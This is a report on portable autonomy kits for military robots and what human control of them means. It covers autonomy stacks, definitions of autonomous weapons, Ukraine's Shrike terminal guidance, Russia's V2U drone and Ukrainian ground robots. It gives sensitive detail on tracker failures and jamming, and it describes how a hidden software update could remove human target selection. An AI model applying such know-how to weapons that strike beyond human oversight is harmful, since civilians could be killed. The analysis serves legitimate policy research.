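# Portable autonomous control systems for military robots and human control

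## What a portable autonomous control system is, and what human control of it means

A portable autonomous control system is a package of hardware and software that lets a military robot navigate, recognise objects and carry out tasks with little or no human steering. Its owner can fit it to many different machines. In the simplest case, a technician installs the same small computer and software in a truck, a four-rotor drone and a motorboat. In each, the computer uses cameras and other sensors to work out where to go, then controls the truck's steering and brakes, the drone's rotor speeds, or the boat's throttle and rudder.

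Companies already sell products close to this description. Auterion says its *Skynode X* onboard computer controls multicopter and fixed-wing drones, ground rovers and unmanned boats. Shield AI (2026), an American defence company, reports that its Hivemind software has piloted more than 30 kinds of machine, including F-16 fighters, helicopters, drone boats and ground vehicles. These are manufacturers' statements, and the number of kinds of machine does not show how well the software handles each one.

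The host machine is the vehicle or aircraft that carries the system. A soldier who used to steer it now gives it a task, then either watches it or loses contact. What the soldier still controls depends on which jobs the software has taken over.

### The autonomy stack

Engineers call the software an autonomy stack because it consists of layers, each of which passes its output to the next. Companies keep most military stacks private, but *The Unified Autonomy Stack*, from the Autonomous Robots Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes in detail a civilian research stack with the usual arrangement. The lab developed the stack's parts over a decade in caves, mines, ship tanks and forests, and runs the stack on flying and walking robots.

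Perception turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings. The Norwegian robots carry cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and an inertial unit (which measures acceleration and rotation). To locate an object, the software draws a box around it in the camera image, projects the laser points into the same image and groups the points that fall inside the box. This produces a labelled volume with a position. Smoke, dust and featureless walls degrade the data, the map can omit thin wires, and a recognition program can mislabel even a clear picture.

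Localisation works out where the robot is. A satellite receiver would supply the position directly, but an enemy can jam satellite signals or imitate them, so a military robot often has to estimate its position from its own sensors. The Norwegian software does this while it builds its map. It searches for the recent path that best fits all the measurements together, which in simplified form means solving

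$$X^{*} = \arg\min_{X}\Big[\lVert e_0\rVert^2_{\Sigma_0} + \sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2_{\Sigma_i}\Big]$$

Here $X$ stands for the robot's positions, speeds and orientations over a short stretch of time, together with the errors of its inertial sensors. Each $e_i$ is the mismatch between one measurement and the measurement that $X$ would have produced. $\Sigma_i$ represents the uncertainty of that measurement, so a noisy radar return counts for less than a precise laser return, and $e_0$ carries forward the previous estimate. The output is a position and a map. The typical failure is drift, in which small errors add up with no outside signal to correct them. A long tunnel with identical walls is especially bad because several positions fit the measurements about equally well.

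The planning layer computes a path from the map, the robot's position and a goal. The lab's planner scatters random points around the robot, keeps the points and connecting lines that touch no obstacle, and searches the resulting network for a good route. For ground robots it also checks whether the terrain is passable. These checks rely on the map, so errors in the map can make a path unsafe. If the goal lies in unexplored space, the planner picks a point toward the goal near the edge of the known map, sends the robot there, and repeats the process with the new data.

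Vehicle control turns the path into speed or acceleration commands, which a standard autopilot or motor controller carries out. A controller that only follows the path will hit any obstacle that the map omits or misplaces, and the lab criticises conventional designs for this single point of failure. Its own stack adds a routine that reads the live range sensors and can leave the planned path. It also adds a last-resort filter that alters the command when a collision is imminent. But the filter depends on a short window of recent map data, and the lab has not yet connected it to the one of its two navigation routines that it trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method.

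Mission management is the layer above these. It uses the operator's orders, the battery state and the robot's progress to set the next goal, which may be to explore, inspect, go to a point or return. The Norwegian planner does some of this work, including ordering the robot home in time for the journey back. Mission management can fail even when every other layer works, because the software may correctly carry out an order after the reason for it has gone.

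The last part is the operator's screen and the radio link. The robot sends video, its position and warnings, and the operator sends back orders. Delay, jamming or a narrow camera view can leave the operator with an old or partial picture. Designers therefore have to decide, long before a mission starts, whether the robot will stop, return or carry on when the link drops. For an armed robot, that decision greatly affects how much control humans have.

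### Three senses of "portable"

Manufacturers use the word "portable", or words like it, for three properties that do not always come together.

One kind of portable autonomous control system is a kit of computer, sensors and software that a crew can bolt onto an ordinary vehicle to turn it into a robot. The Defense Post's *Overland AI Unveils 'Spark'* (2025) describes one such kit from the American start-up Overland AI. Spark adds lidar and high-resolution stereo cameras to a ground vehicle, connects the vehicle to the company's driving software and lets operators follow its movements by GPS.

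Software can also be portable if engineers can move it to another machine. The Norwegian lab reports that its stack needs few adjustments between robots, but the full stack so far supports only rotorcraft and certain ground robots. The lab has tested only separate modules on fixed-wing aircraft and underwater robots. Fixed-wing aircraft are harder to support partly because they have to keep moving while the software looks for a new path, whereas a multicopter can hover. An open interface, which is a published specification for exchanging data and commands, makes it easier to move software between machines.

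A control station is portable if a soldier can carry it. The station's size doesn't indicate how autonomous the robot is, because a tablet can control either a robot that drives itself or one that the soldier must steer continuously.

### Retrofit kits before and after machine learning

Add-on drivers are older than current AI. In August 2015, Kairos Autonomi demonstrated its Pronto4 kit in a Humvee at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The U.S. Army said the kit looked like a headless metal skeleton in the driver's seat, with two jointed legs strapped to the pedals and a ring of actuators around the steering column. It fitted in a rucksack. Installation took seven minutes and 32 seconds, removal under six minutes, and the Humvee needed no permanent changes. An operator drove with an eight-inch tablet that showed live video and satellite position. The company's president, Troy Takach, had aimed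 for a driver that "didn't have to be fully autonomous", and the demonstration is better evidence that the kit installs quickly than that it can drive independently.

Shephard Media's *TORC Robotics unveils UGV conversion kits* describes how TORC split the conversion into kits that a customer could buy separately. A by-wire kit let a computer control the vehicle's basic functions and added an emergency stop. A second kit added remote driving, with a handheld transmitter that could stop the vehicle over its own radio link. An autonomy kit added navigation software, which the company said had worked for extended periods without satellite positioning.

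Machine learning changed how engineers produce the software. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes this shift in military decision-support programs, where developers once wrote rules by hand and now train models on large amounts of data. Such models can recognise tanks, aircraft or soldiers in live sensor feeds. Some companies train models to do the whole task of driving. Scout AI presents its Fury system as fully learned and camera-only, in contrast to "hand-engineered" stacks (ASDNews, *Scout AI Awarded Army UxS Autonomy Contract*, 2025). Cameras are cheap and emit nothing that an enemy could detect. But when the whole task is learned, engineers may have no separate map or plan to inspect if the vehicle goes wrong. The U.S. Army scheduled demonstrations of commercial systems on existing vehicles for May 2026, with reliability among the things to assess (*Army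 awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy*).

Training also introduces errors that are hard to spot. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a program that learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It sorted new pictures correctly, but it relied on the snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures contained. It would have labeled a husky in snow as a wolf, and tests on similar pictures would not have exposed the mistake.

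### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about control often start from a person's place in the cycle, or loop, of sensing, choosing and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each use of force before the machine acts. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a supervisor stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without approval, and no supervisor can intervene.

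A single robot can fall under different labels for different tasks. Suppose a tracked robot with a machine gun patrols the fence of an air base. The guard is on the loop for driving, because the robot follows its route and avoids obstacles by itself while the guard watches the video and can halt it. When the recognition software marks a figure near the fence, the gun stays locked until the guard has looked at the picture and approved a shot, so the guard is in the loop for firing. Calling the whole robot "autonomous" would hide the most important difference, which is that it needs the guard's approval to fire but not to drive.

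Now suppose the base commander changes one setting so that the robot fires ten seconds after a warning unless the guard objects. The chassis, sensors and gun are the same, but the guard has moved from in the loop to on the loop for firing. A 2011 UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note, which the British campaign group Article 36 quotes in *Killer Robots* (2013), describes an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor. The ministry judged that it would take "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors.

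### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

With the new setting, the patrol robot meets the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon system, which is a weapon that, once switched on, "can select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this definition the standard view and find that the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch also hold it.

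The main dispute is over how broad the definition is. The standard view covers missile interceptors, missiles that home in on radar and even landmines, some of which have existed for decades. Lundgren and Wood add that, read literally, the definition could also include combat dogs, or a chatbot that picks out foreign internet users and sends them propaganda. It could also exclude a broken weapon, because the definition requires that a weapon "can" engage targets, and a broken one can't at that moment.

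Other definitions are stricter. In 2017 the UK Ministry of Defence reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. It has since softened that wording. The philosophers Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal, and may also be able to change the rules by which it does so. Lundgren and Wood object that a weapon that rewrites its behaviour in the field could not pass the testing that the law requires, so the definition would settle in advance whether autonomous weapons are legal. The objection is strongest against definitions that require a weapon to be able to change its rules, which Taddeo and Blanchard's does not.

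Lundgren and Wood propose a broad base definition to which users add details for each purpose. They define autonomous weapon systems as machine-based weapon systems that, if they function properly, can identify, select and engage targets after activation without human input at the time.

Diplomats have argued over the same boundary. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), a draft from the United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system is still covered if a person has set the target's parameters, so a weapon ordered to attack "tanks, in this valley, for the next hour" would be included. The group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that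 the group had adopted its final report, which includes a characterisation of these weapons, by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The word "lethal" was also disputed. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, wants it removed and favours a broad definition. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many delegations pointed out that a broad definition would not ban everything it covers, since states could write the prohibitions separately. The draft wording's reference to a combination matters for portable systems because a navigation kit on a supply truck falls outside the wording, but the same kit may become part of an autonomous weapon once someone adds a gun and target-selection software.

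### Meaningful human control

A definition classifies machines but doesn't specify how much control people should keep. The group Article 36 proposed the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 paper, in response to a British promise that weapons would always remain under human control. It argued that a person sets some parameters for every autonomous weapon, so promising human control alone rules out very little.

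Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack, and listed three requirements. The operator and the planners need to know about the target area, why the system has suggested a target, the mission's aim and the weapon's likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result. One attack may include several objects, but Article 36 held that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each need fresh consideration. The guard with a ten-second veto would not meet the second requirement, because the system fires if the guard does nothing.

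People soon began using "meaningful human control" without the words "individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, asks whether people mean control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. An off switch might be enough for control over the weapon as a whole, but it would fall far short of Article 36's demand. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still found no universally accepted definition. The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

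Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to give the idea a firmer basis. They start from a theory of moral responsibility in which people control an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. They treat the machine as part of that process. They argue that a person who merely presses a button when a light comes on is in the loop but may lack both the information and the options that control requires.

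Their first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. It would have to detect whether children were present at a target, and its behaviour would have to change if the commander's reasons for attacking changed. The wolf program fails this test even when all its answers are correct, because changing the background would change its answer. No sensor is perfect, so designers have to set a threshold of reliability. People can also disagree about whose reasons are relevant.

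The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible. The philosophers compare this to drunk driving, where the driver's responsibility for a crash goes back to the earlier choice to drink.

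On this account, people can have control without making a decision just before each shot, though the scholar Peter Asaro considers such a decision necessary. Mark Roorda argues that proper targeting procedures before launch can suffice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a person can exercise control from a distance, but doubt that present procedures are enough. A commander would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, its resistance to tampering and the training of its operators, and a formal duty to judge these things does not give the commander the knowledge to do so.

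Its proponents accept the account's uncomfortable consequence that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control of it. The account's conditions for control help identify who is responsible, but other rules must forbid the attack. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) also finds an ambiguity in the framework that needs resolving before designers can use it.

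Its most useful case for portable systems is one in which nobody intends harm. The programmers know the software's limits but assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the software because they have had too little training. The tracing condition requires someone who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its use, and here no one does both, so there is a responsibility gap. This split can arise more easily with an add-on kit, since one company may write the software, another may build the vehicle, and a unit in the field may join the two. The sergeant who installs the kit may know who is responsible for its shots but not know, as the programmer does, that snow confuses the recognition software.

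## A guidance module fitted to 50,000 Ukrainian attack drones

In 2026 Auterion received its largest order so far, for equipment that lets 50,000 Ukrainian attack drones follow a moving target without a pilot steering them. The module, Skynode S, is a small onboard computer with flight-control and guidance software. The drone is the Shrike, an explosive-carrying first-person-view (FPV) model made by the Ukrainian company SkyFall. Its pilot wears goggles that show live video from the drone's front camera, and until now usually had to steer it all the way to the target.

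Assodigitale's *Ucraina, accordo da 100 milioni per dotare 50.000 droni di IA* (2026) values the deal at $100 million and cites Reuters as reporting that the money came from Germany. A Shrike with the module costs about $2,000, five times the $400 price of a manual one. The deal also works out to $2,000 per drone, so the contract may pay for complete drones as well as the modules.

Assodigitale's account contains no delivery figures. On 20 November 2026, Auterion and SkyFall agreed to found a joint venture to build Shrikes in Germany, according to hartpunkt's *Auterion und SkyFall wollen Shrike-Strike-Drohnen nun auch in Deutschland fertigen* (2026). The venture would use a new factory and supply Ukraine at high volume (Singsit, *Auterion and SkyFall plan German drone factory for Ukraine*, 2026). Auterion's separate German venture with Airlogix, another Ukrainian firm, won a contract for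 thousands of heavier strike drones, according to Evertiq's *Auterion Airlogix JV receives contract for AI-guided strike systems* (2026).

The order is large for a guidance module but small compared with the number of drones Ukraine uses. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI functions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. Ukrainian forces used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study, so 50,000 drones would last about a week at that rate.

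### One attack, from launch to impact

A crew starts with a target area and, usually, a decision to attack. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a typical FPV strike involves three to six people, including a commander who makes that decision. The pilot flies the drone towards the area using live video and verbal directions from a navigator, who can often watch the target through a reconnaissance drone. At this stage the crew can still change the route, the target or the decision to attack.

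The pilot then marks a target, which on the Shrike can be up to about half a mile (800 metres) away. When CSIS watched a demonstration of a similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, the pilot found a truck in an enlarged part of the picture and flipped a switch, and the software drew a red square around it. The pilot may know little about the object from the video alone. A Ukrainian drone maker said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres (Stepanenko, 2025, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*). If the Shrike's camera has the same limit, a pilot who marks a target from the maximum distance depends on other people and other drones to identify it. The pilot can fly closer for a better view, but that may bring the drone within range of a jammer.

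Once the pilot switches on terminal guidance, the software steers the drone. In The Fourth Law's module, one program follows the object in the picture while another flies the drone. While the radio link holds, a Shrike pilot can cancel the attack or choose another target. On VGI-9, another widely used Ukrainian module, the pilot can also make small corrections to the aim. The pilot is on the loop at this stage. The view improves as the drone approaches, so the pilot may only then see that the "military truck" is a civilian van.

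If hills, buildings or jamming cut the link, the Shrike keeps flying towards the marked object. The pilot has only the last picture received and can no longer cancel the attack, correct it or choose another target. The crew may still see the target through another drone. *The New York Times* described such a strike in December 2025, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. A pilot handed control of a Bumblebee drone to its software, the link failed during the descent, and a second drone filmed the Bumblebee hitting a building. If soldiers climbed out of a target vehicle with their hands raised during a similar attack, the crew could watch them surrender but could not call off the drone.

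At 60 kilometres an hour, a speed mentioned by one of Molloy's interviewees, a drone covers the last 800 metres in 48 seconds. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, which the same drone would cross in 12 to 18 seconds. The pilot therefore tends to lose the link just as the picture becomes most informative.

Designers could have the drone turn away whenever the link drops. This would preserve the pilot's veto, but any jammer near the target could then stop the attack, and the army would lose the main benefit it paid for. The attack begins with the positive human action that Article 36 demanded, but the pilot takes that action based on what they knew when the link was last working.

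### Why armies want it, and the alternative of a cable

A jammer transmits strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, which drowns out the pilot's commands and the drone's video. Terminal guidance lets the pilot mark a target from outside a small jammer's range and leave the last stretch to the onboard computer, which steers by camera and needs no radio signal.

The radio link between pilot and drone also has problems other than enemy jamming. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025), who spent six months in a Ukrainian drone team, reports that the signal often failed as a drone descended because buildings, hills and other obstacles blocked it. Ukrainian jammers brought down the team's own drones, and other drones on the same channel interfered with theirs. Delay also makes moving targets harder to hit. CSIS gives delays of two to three seconds,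 during which a truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour moves 22 to 33 metres.

Both armies also have fibre-optic drones, which resist jamming while leaving the pilot in control. The drone unrolls a thin glass cable that carries commands and video, so the pilot can see and steer until impact. Molloy gives a typical range of 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, with later reports of 40 to 50. But the spool adds weight, and the cable can snag on trees or tangle if the drone circles. Jajcay put the cost of a drone with ten kilometres of cable at about twice that of a comparable radio-controlled model. Drones with terminal guidance are freer and more agile, but their crews may lose control in the final seconds.

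### How a tracker loses or swaps its target

A simple tracker stores an image of the marked object and looks for the closest match in each new video frame. It has to update the stored image as the object turns and grows larger in the picture. If the object passes behind a tree or into smoke, the closest match may be something else. The tracker may then store an image of the wrong object and keep following it.

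Some trackers do not identify the type of object they are following. Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, steers towards a high-contrast moving object that its operator has chosen, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. It does not classify the object as a tank or a car, so its software would not detect a switch from one to the other. A tracker that also recognises object types could detect that error, but it could still confuse two trucks of the same model.

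Stepanenko describes combat footage published in January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, turned aside at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The footage does not show why this happened, but a tracker that had switched targets would behave the same way. If the debris had been a civilian car, investigators would also have had to work out who was liable for the switch.

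Soldiers can learn to use these functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. This opens the job to people who could never fly an FPV drone by hand. Such short training may also produce pilots who know which switch to flip but not when the tracker is likely to fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is meant to exclude this kind of ignorance.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

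The most quoted figure comes from CSIS's study of Ukraine, which finds that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, some of whom sell these systems. It does not describe a trial in which similar crews attacked similar targets with and without guidance. It also counts hits generously, since Ukrainian forces expect the drone to strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than at an exact point.

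The success rate without AI guidance depends heavily on the pilot. Operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap FPV drones typically succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. In July 2024, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that the rate was 30 to 50 per cent for most units and as little as 10 per cent for new pilots, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. The same official predicted that AI-operated drones would reach about 80 per cent. This forecast was circulating before drones with such guidance were common, so later interviews may partly repeat it.

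By Jajcay's count, a manually flown drone reached the right target, hit it and exploded in 43 per cent of the team's sorties. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when Jajcay included missions that commanders had requested but the team had declined because of weather, faults or interference. Enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of sorties, unannounced Ukrainian jamming in about 3 per cent, and interference from other drones in at least another 3 per cent. In about 10 per cent of sorties, the drone hit the target but its warhead failed to explode.

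These numbers allow a rough check on the claims for guidance. If guidance had turned every sortie lost to jamming or interference into a success, the team's rate would have risen from 43 to about 80 per cent. This assumes that every pilot had marked the target before losing the link and that every warhead worked. Guidance might also have prevented some ordinary misses. A rate of 70 to 80 per cent is possible for a team like this one, but only if nearly everything else goes well. Jajcay's count comes from one team on one part of the front, so it cannot be used as an average for the whole army.

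The price difference makes the exact rate important. If $P$ is the price of a drone and $h$ is the share of drones that hit, the average spending on drones per hit is

$$C = \frac{P}{h}$$

At the midpoints of CSIS's ranges, a manual Shrike costs about $2,700 per hit ($400 / 0.15), and so does a guided one ($2,000 / 0.75). At Jajcay's 43 per cent hit rate, manual drones would cost about $930 per hit, while a $2,000 drone would cost at least $2,000 per hit. Guidance can still be worth buying, because the calculation leaves out the crew's time and the danger they face, and manual drones cannot reach some targets. Cheaper modules would also change the result, and The Fourth Law told CSIS that its module costs around $50 to $100.

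Reports from the front disagree about how well guidance works. The drone maker that Stepanenko cites had tested such drones for almost two years and still called the technology "raw" in May 2025. It usually worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but crews struggled to get four-rotor drones close enough to use it, and the drones had trouble following moving targets. Terminal guidance also cannot help when jamming cuts the link soon after launch, before the pilot has marked a target. Later accounts are more favourable. A Ukrainian pilot quoted in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* said that hitting one tank would have been impossible without the guidance. A commentator argues in the newsletter Trench Art that wide adoption of the technology from 2025 largely solved the jamming problem that Jajcay had described. The technology probably improved after Jajcay left the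 front, but stories of successful strikes cannot establish a hit rate because they leave out the failures.

### The Russian V2U

In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of the V2U, a Russian fixed-wing attack drone. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the drone's key feature was the ability to "autonomously search for and select targets". By this account, the V2U's software finds an object as well as following it, whereas the Shrike's software follows an object that a pilot has marked.

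According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025), the Russian V2U drone launches from a catapult, carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead and is thought to navigate by comparing video of the ground with images stored on board. An American-made Nvidia Jetson Orin computer processes the images. CSIS adds that the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a publicly available program for detecting objects in images. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who has examined recovered V2Us, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day.

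Investigators have relied heavily on one component, the radio. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had mobile-network modems, which an operator could use to fly the drone manually. Beskrestnov later reported at least three with no modem, according to Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication*, and CSIS describes more from October and November. But Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency* reports that a V2U found in February 2026 had a new modem that joins drones into a relay network and allows real-time control.

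A missing modem is good evidence that nobody could approve or cancel the attack during the flight. It does not prove that the software chose the target, since a drone with no radio might fly to a location that its crew had entered before launch. The evidence that the software chose the target is the image-processing computer, the detection program and the drones' behaviour. Finding a modem would not show that a person made the choice either, because an operator might use it only to watch.

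The best-known incident was in May 2025 in Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and dived at them. CSIS treats the attack as evidence that the drones selected targets by themselves and made decisions as a group. But V2Us still had modems then and could be flown by hand, so outside observers cannot rule out that a person picked the targets. Long War Journal also warns that the account rests on the assumption that the targets were civilian. If they were, the software may have failed to distinguish them from military targets, or its developers may have programmed it to treat civilian vehicles as legitimate targets, since both armies use them.

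In April 2026 CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. One passage of its later *Defining Autonomy* is more guarded, stating that nobody has fielded full autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. Both assessments depend largely on Ukrainian examinations of captured drones. Ukraine has the wreckage and the expertise, but it also has an interest in drawing attention to Russian attacks on civilians. Some V2Us can probably choose targets without a person, but how often they do so in combat, and how often they choose wrongly, is unknown.

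### Could an update remove the human choice?

Auterion describes the Shrike with its module as a guided munition whose target a person chooses. On that description, it falls outside the American definition of an autonomous weapon system. Lundgren and Wood's definition excludes malfunctions such as a tracker jumping from a tank to a van, which a critic could otherwise say is in effect selecting the van. The classification therefore seems sound for the software as described, even though such an error could kill the wrong people.

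However, the classification depends on the software, which the owner can change. Assodigitale reports that the Shrike kits can receive updates that would let one pilot direct an autonomous swarm, which Auterion has demonstrated with three drones in the United States. Auterion says it wants to keep a person in target selection, but this is a policy that the company or its customer could change.

Other Ukrainian firms are working on automatic target selection with similarly small equipment. ZIR, which CSIS profiles, sells a module about the size of a bar of soap that detects targets automatically. Its program recognises infantry, tanks and artillery, as well as civilian cars. The company wants drones to fly to a zone, find targets and attack them without communication. The Fourth Law was testing automatic targeting on very inexpensive hardware by early 2025. In May 2025 Ukraine's digital minister,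 Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a carrier drone that could find and strike targets with two smaller drones, though Stepanenko thought it was unclear how autonomous the system really was.

This doesn't prove that a Shrike could do the same after an update. Its guidance program is designed for an $18 processor, while the V2U carries a much more powerful computer. A program that picks its own targets also needs a good enough camera and training pictures of the right objects. ZIR's claims do not show how its software performs on a Shrike. But a poor target-selection program could still run on cheap hardware, and a military under pressure might accept more mistakes.

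Such an update could leave the camera, computer and radio unchanged, so an inspector with a captured or parked drone would need access to its software to detect it. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt their programs to stop Russia from copying them, and that encryption would also hinder an outside inspector. Watching an attack might not reveal the update either, because a drone that loses its link after a pilot marks a truck can look just like one that found the truck by itself.

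The change would be harder to hide from the crew, who would notice that they no longer had to mark a target. Developers and any officials with access to the code and test records could also see it. Their rules therefore matter more than the drone's appearance. When CSIS published its study in March 2025, Ukrainian law and policy did not formally define an autonomous weapon, and human approval of attacks was current practice. Military officials told CSIS that they wanted to extend autonomy wherever it made operations more effective, while leaving the decision to attack with a person.

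## Ground robots in Ukraine and in DARPA's off-road driving programme

Ukrainian soldiers sent ground robots on about 112,000 supply and evacuation missions in the first eight months of 2026. Most of those robots had little or no ability to drive themselves. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds experimental military technology, spent about five years on software that drives vehicles across open country with nobody steering. American soldiers have used it in exercises but not in combat, as far as public sources show.

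### Supply runs, evacuations and a few attacks

Ukraine's ground robots completed 2,931 missions in November 2025, according to Kabachynskyi's *Ukraine’s Robot Army Is Now Running 7,000 Missions a Month* (2026). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Robots at work* (2026) gives 7,511 missions for January 2026 and 25,143 for August. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 for October.

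Robots took on this work because small attack drones have made the last stretch to the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. Lesia Bidochko wrote in War on the Rocks in September 2026 that supplies pass from trucks to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Some soldiers have had to walk 25 kilometres to reach or leave their positions. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, which has its own ground-robot battalion, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. These figures cover one brigade, but Khartiia, another unit with long experience of ground robots, also reports that supply is the robots' most important role.

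Units log each successful mission in Delta, the army's battlefield-management software, and earn points that they can spend on equipment. Some of the growth in the mission count may therefore come from units recording more of what they already did. The count also hides losses. One Ukrainian soldier was stuck near Russian positions for 33 days, and the rescuers lost six robots before a seventh completed a 64-kilometre trip and brought him back alive. If the log holds only successes, that rescue appears as a single mission.

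Bidochko reports that a 2024 model by the Ukrainian General Staff estimated that systematic use of ground robots could cut personnel losses in supported units by up to 30 per cent. Jorge Rivero, a retired US Marine, writes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the robots have already achieved a reduction of up to 30 per cent. If both writers are referring to the same work, Rivero's article presents a forecast as a result.

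In March 2026, commanders sent a Bizon ground robot to evacuate a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk because they judged the route too heavily mined and too exposed for a normal vehicle. The round trip of about 24 kilometres took 12 hours, an average of about two kilometres an hour including stops. An attack drone hit the robot and it briefly lost communications, but the soldier survived.

Combat missions are rare but get most of the attention. In August 2024 Ukrainian special forces landed on Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land on the Black Sea, and fought there in person. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried a robot to the same shore. The robot drove off the boat and fired on targets with a machine gun that had "AI-assisted" targeting. That term could mean that software only outlines a possible target on a screen, or that it also keeps the gun pointed at the target, so the term doesn't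 show how much the operator decided.

Other accounts are clearer about the human role. *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how one armed robot defended a road junction for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Drones detected Russian movement and sent the targeting data to a remote operator. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that operators near Dobropillya used three aerial drones and two ground robots with machine guns to kill five Russian soldiers. In both cases the machines replaced infantry in dangerous positions, but people still decided whom to shoot.

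### Driving through a video link

Military Times reports that two retired US Army leaders, Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, find that most Ukrainian ground robots are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy. A driver behind the front watches video from the robot and steers it over radio, a satellite terminal or a fibre-optic cable. Sometimes an aerial drone relays the signal.

Remote driving is slow and tiring. Rivero, who operated a bomb-disposal robot in Afghanistan in 2013, once spent nearly 40 minutes guiding it down a shallow ravine. The robot had four cameras, but none gave a clear view of the ground the tracks were about to hit. Rivero had to stop every few metres and switch between the pictures to work out the shape of the ground. Ukrainian drivers have a similar problem, and their video is often poor because satellite terminals may carry as little as 10 megabits per second.

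Longer routes have made this problem worse. Many early Ukrainian robots had a control range of two to five kilometres, but supply and evacuation routes now run 15 to 20 kilometres through the danger zone. Robots typically travel at no more than 15 kilometres an hour, so a driver may need an unbroken connection for hours. As a rough estimate, assuming an average mission of three hours, October's 31,398 missions would have required about 94,000 hours of driving, equivalent to about 127 people steering robots at every moment of the month.

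A robot that cannot drive itself stops when the link drops. Bidochko reports that a broken video link can leave one in a crater or on an exposed road. A guided Shrike flies on to its target if it loses its link. Stopping seems safer for a robot carrying supplies such as water, because it harms nobody while parked, but a wounded passenger may die while the robot waits for a signal. Software that could drive the robot back along a known route would help even if it made no decisions about weapons.

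A robot can lose its link because of jamming or because a supplier restricts the service. In October 2026 Ukrainian officials accused SpaceX, which runs the Starlink satellite service, of restricting fast-moving terminals without warning and disrupting drone missions (*Ukraine accuses SpaceX of crippling drone missions as ties with US worsen* (2026)). Ground robots are much slower than those drones, but many also use Starlink.

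### Workshops, points and orders

Ukrainian robots that do well on test ranges are often first used on their hardest terrain in combat. A design that suits a ruined town may fail in dense woodland, so units make their own changes to the robots.

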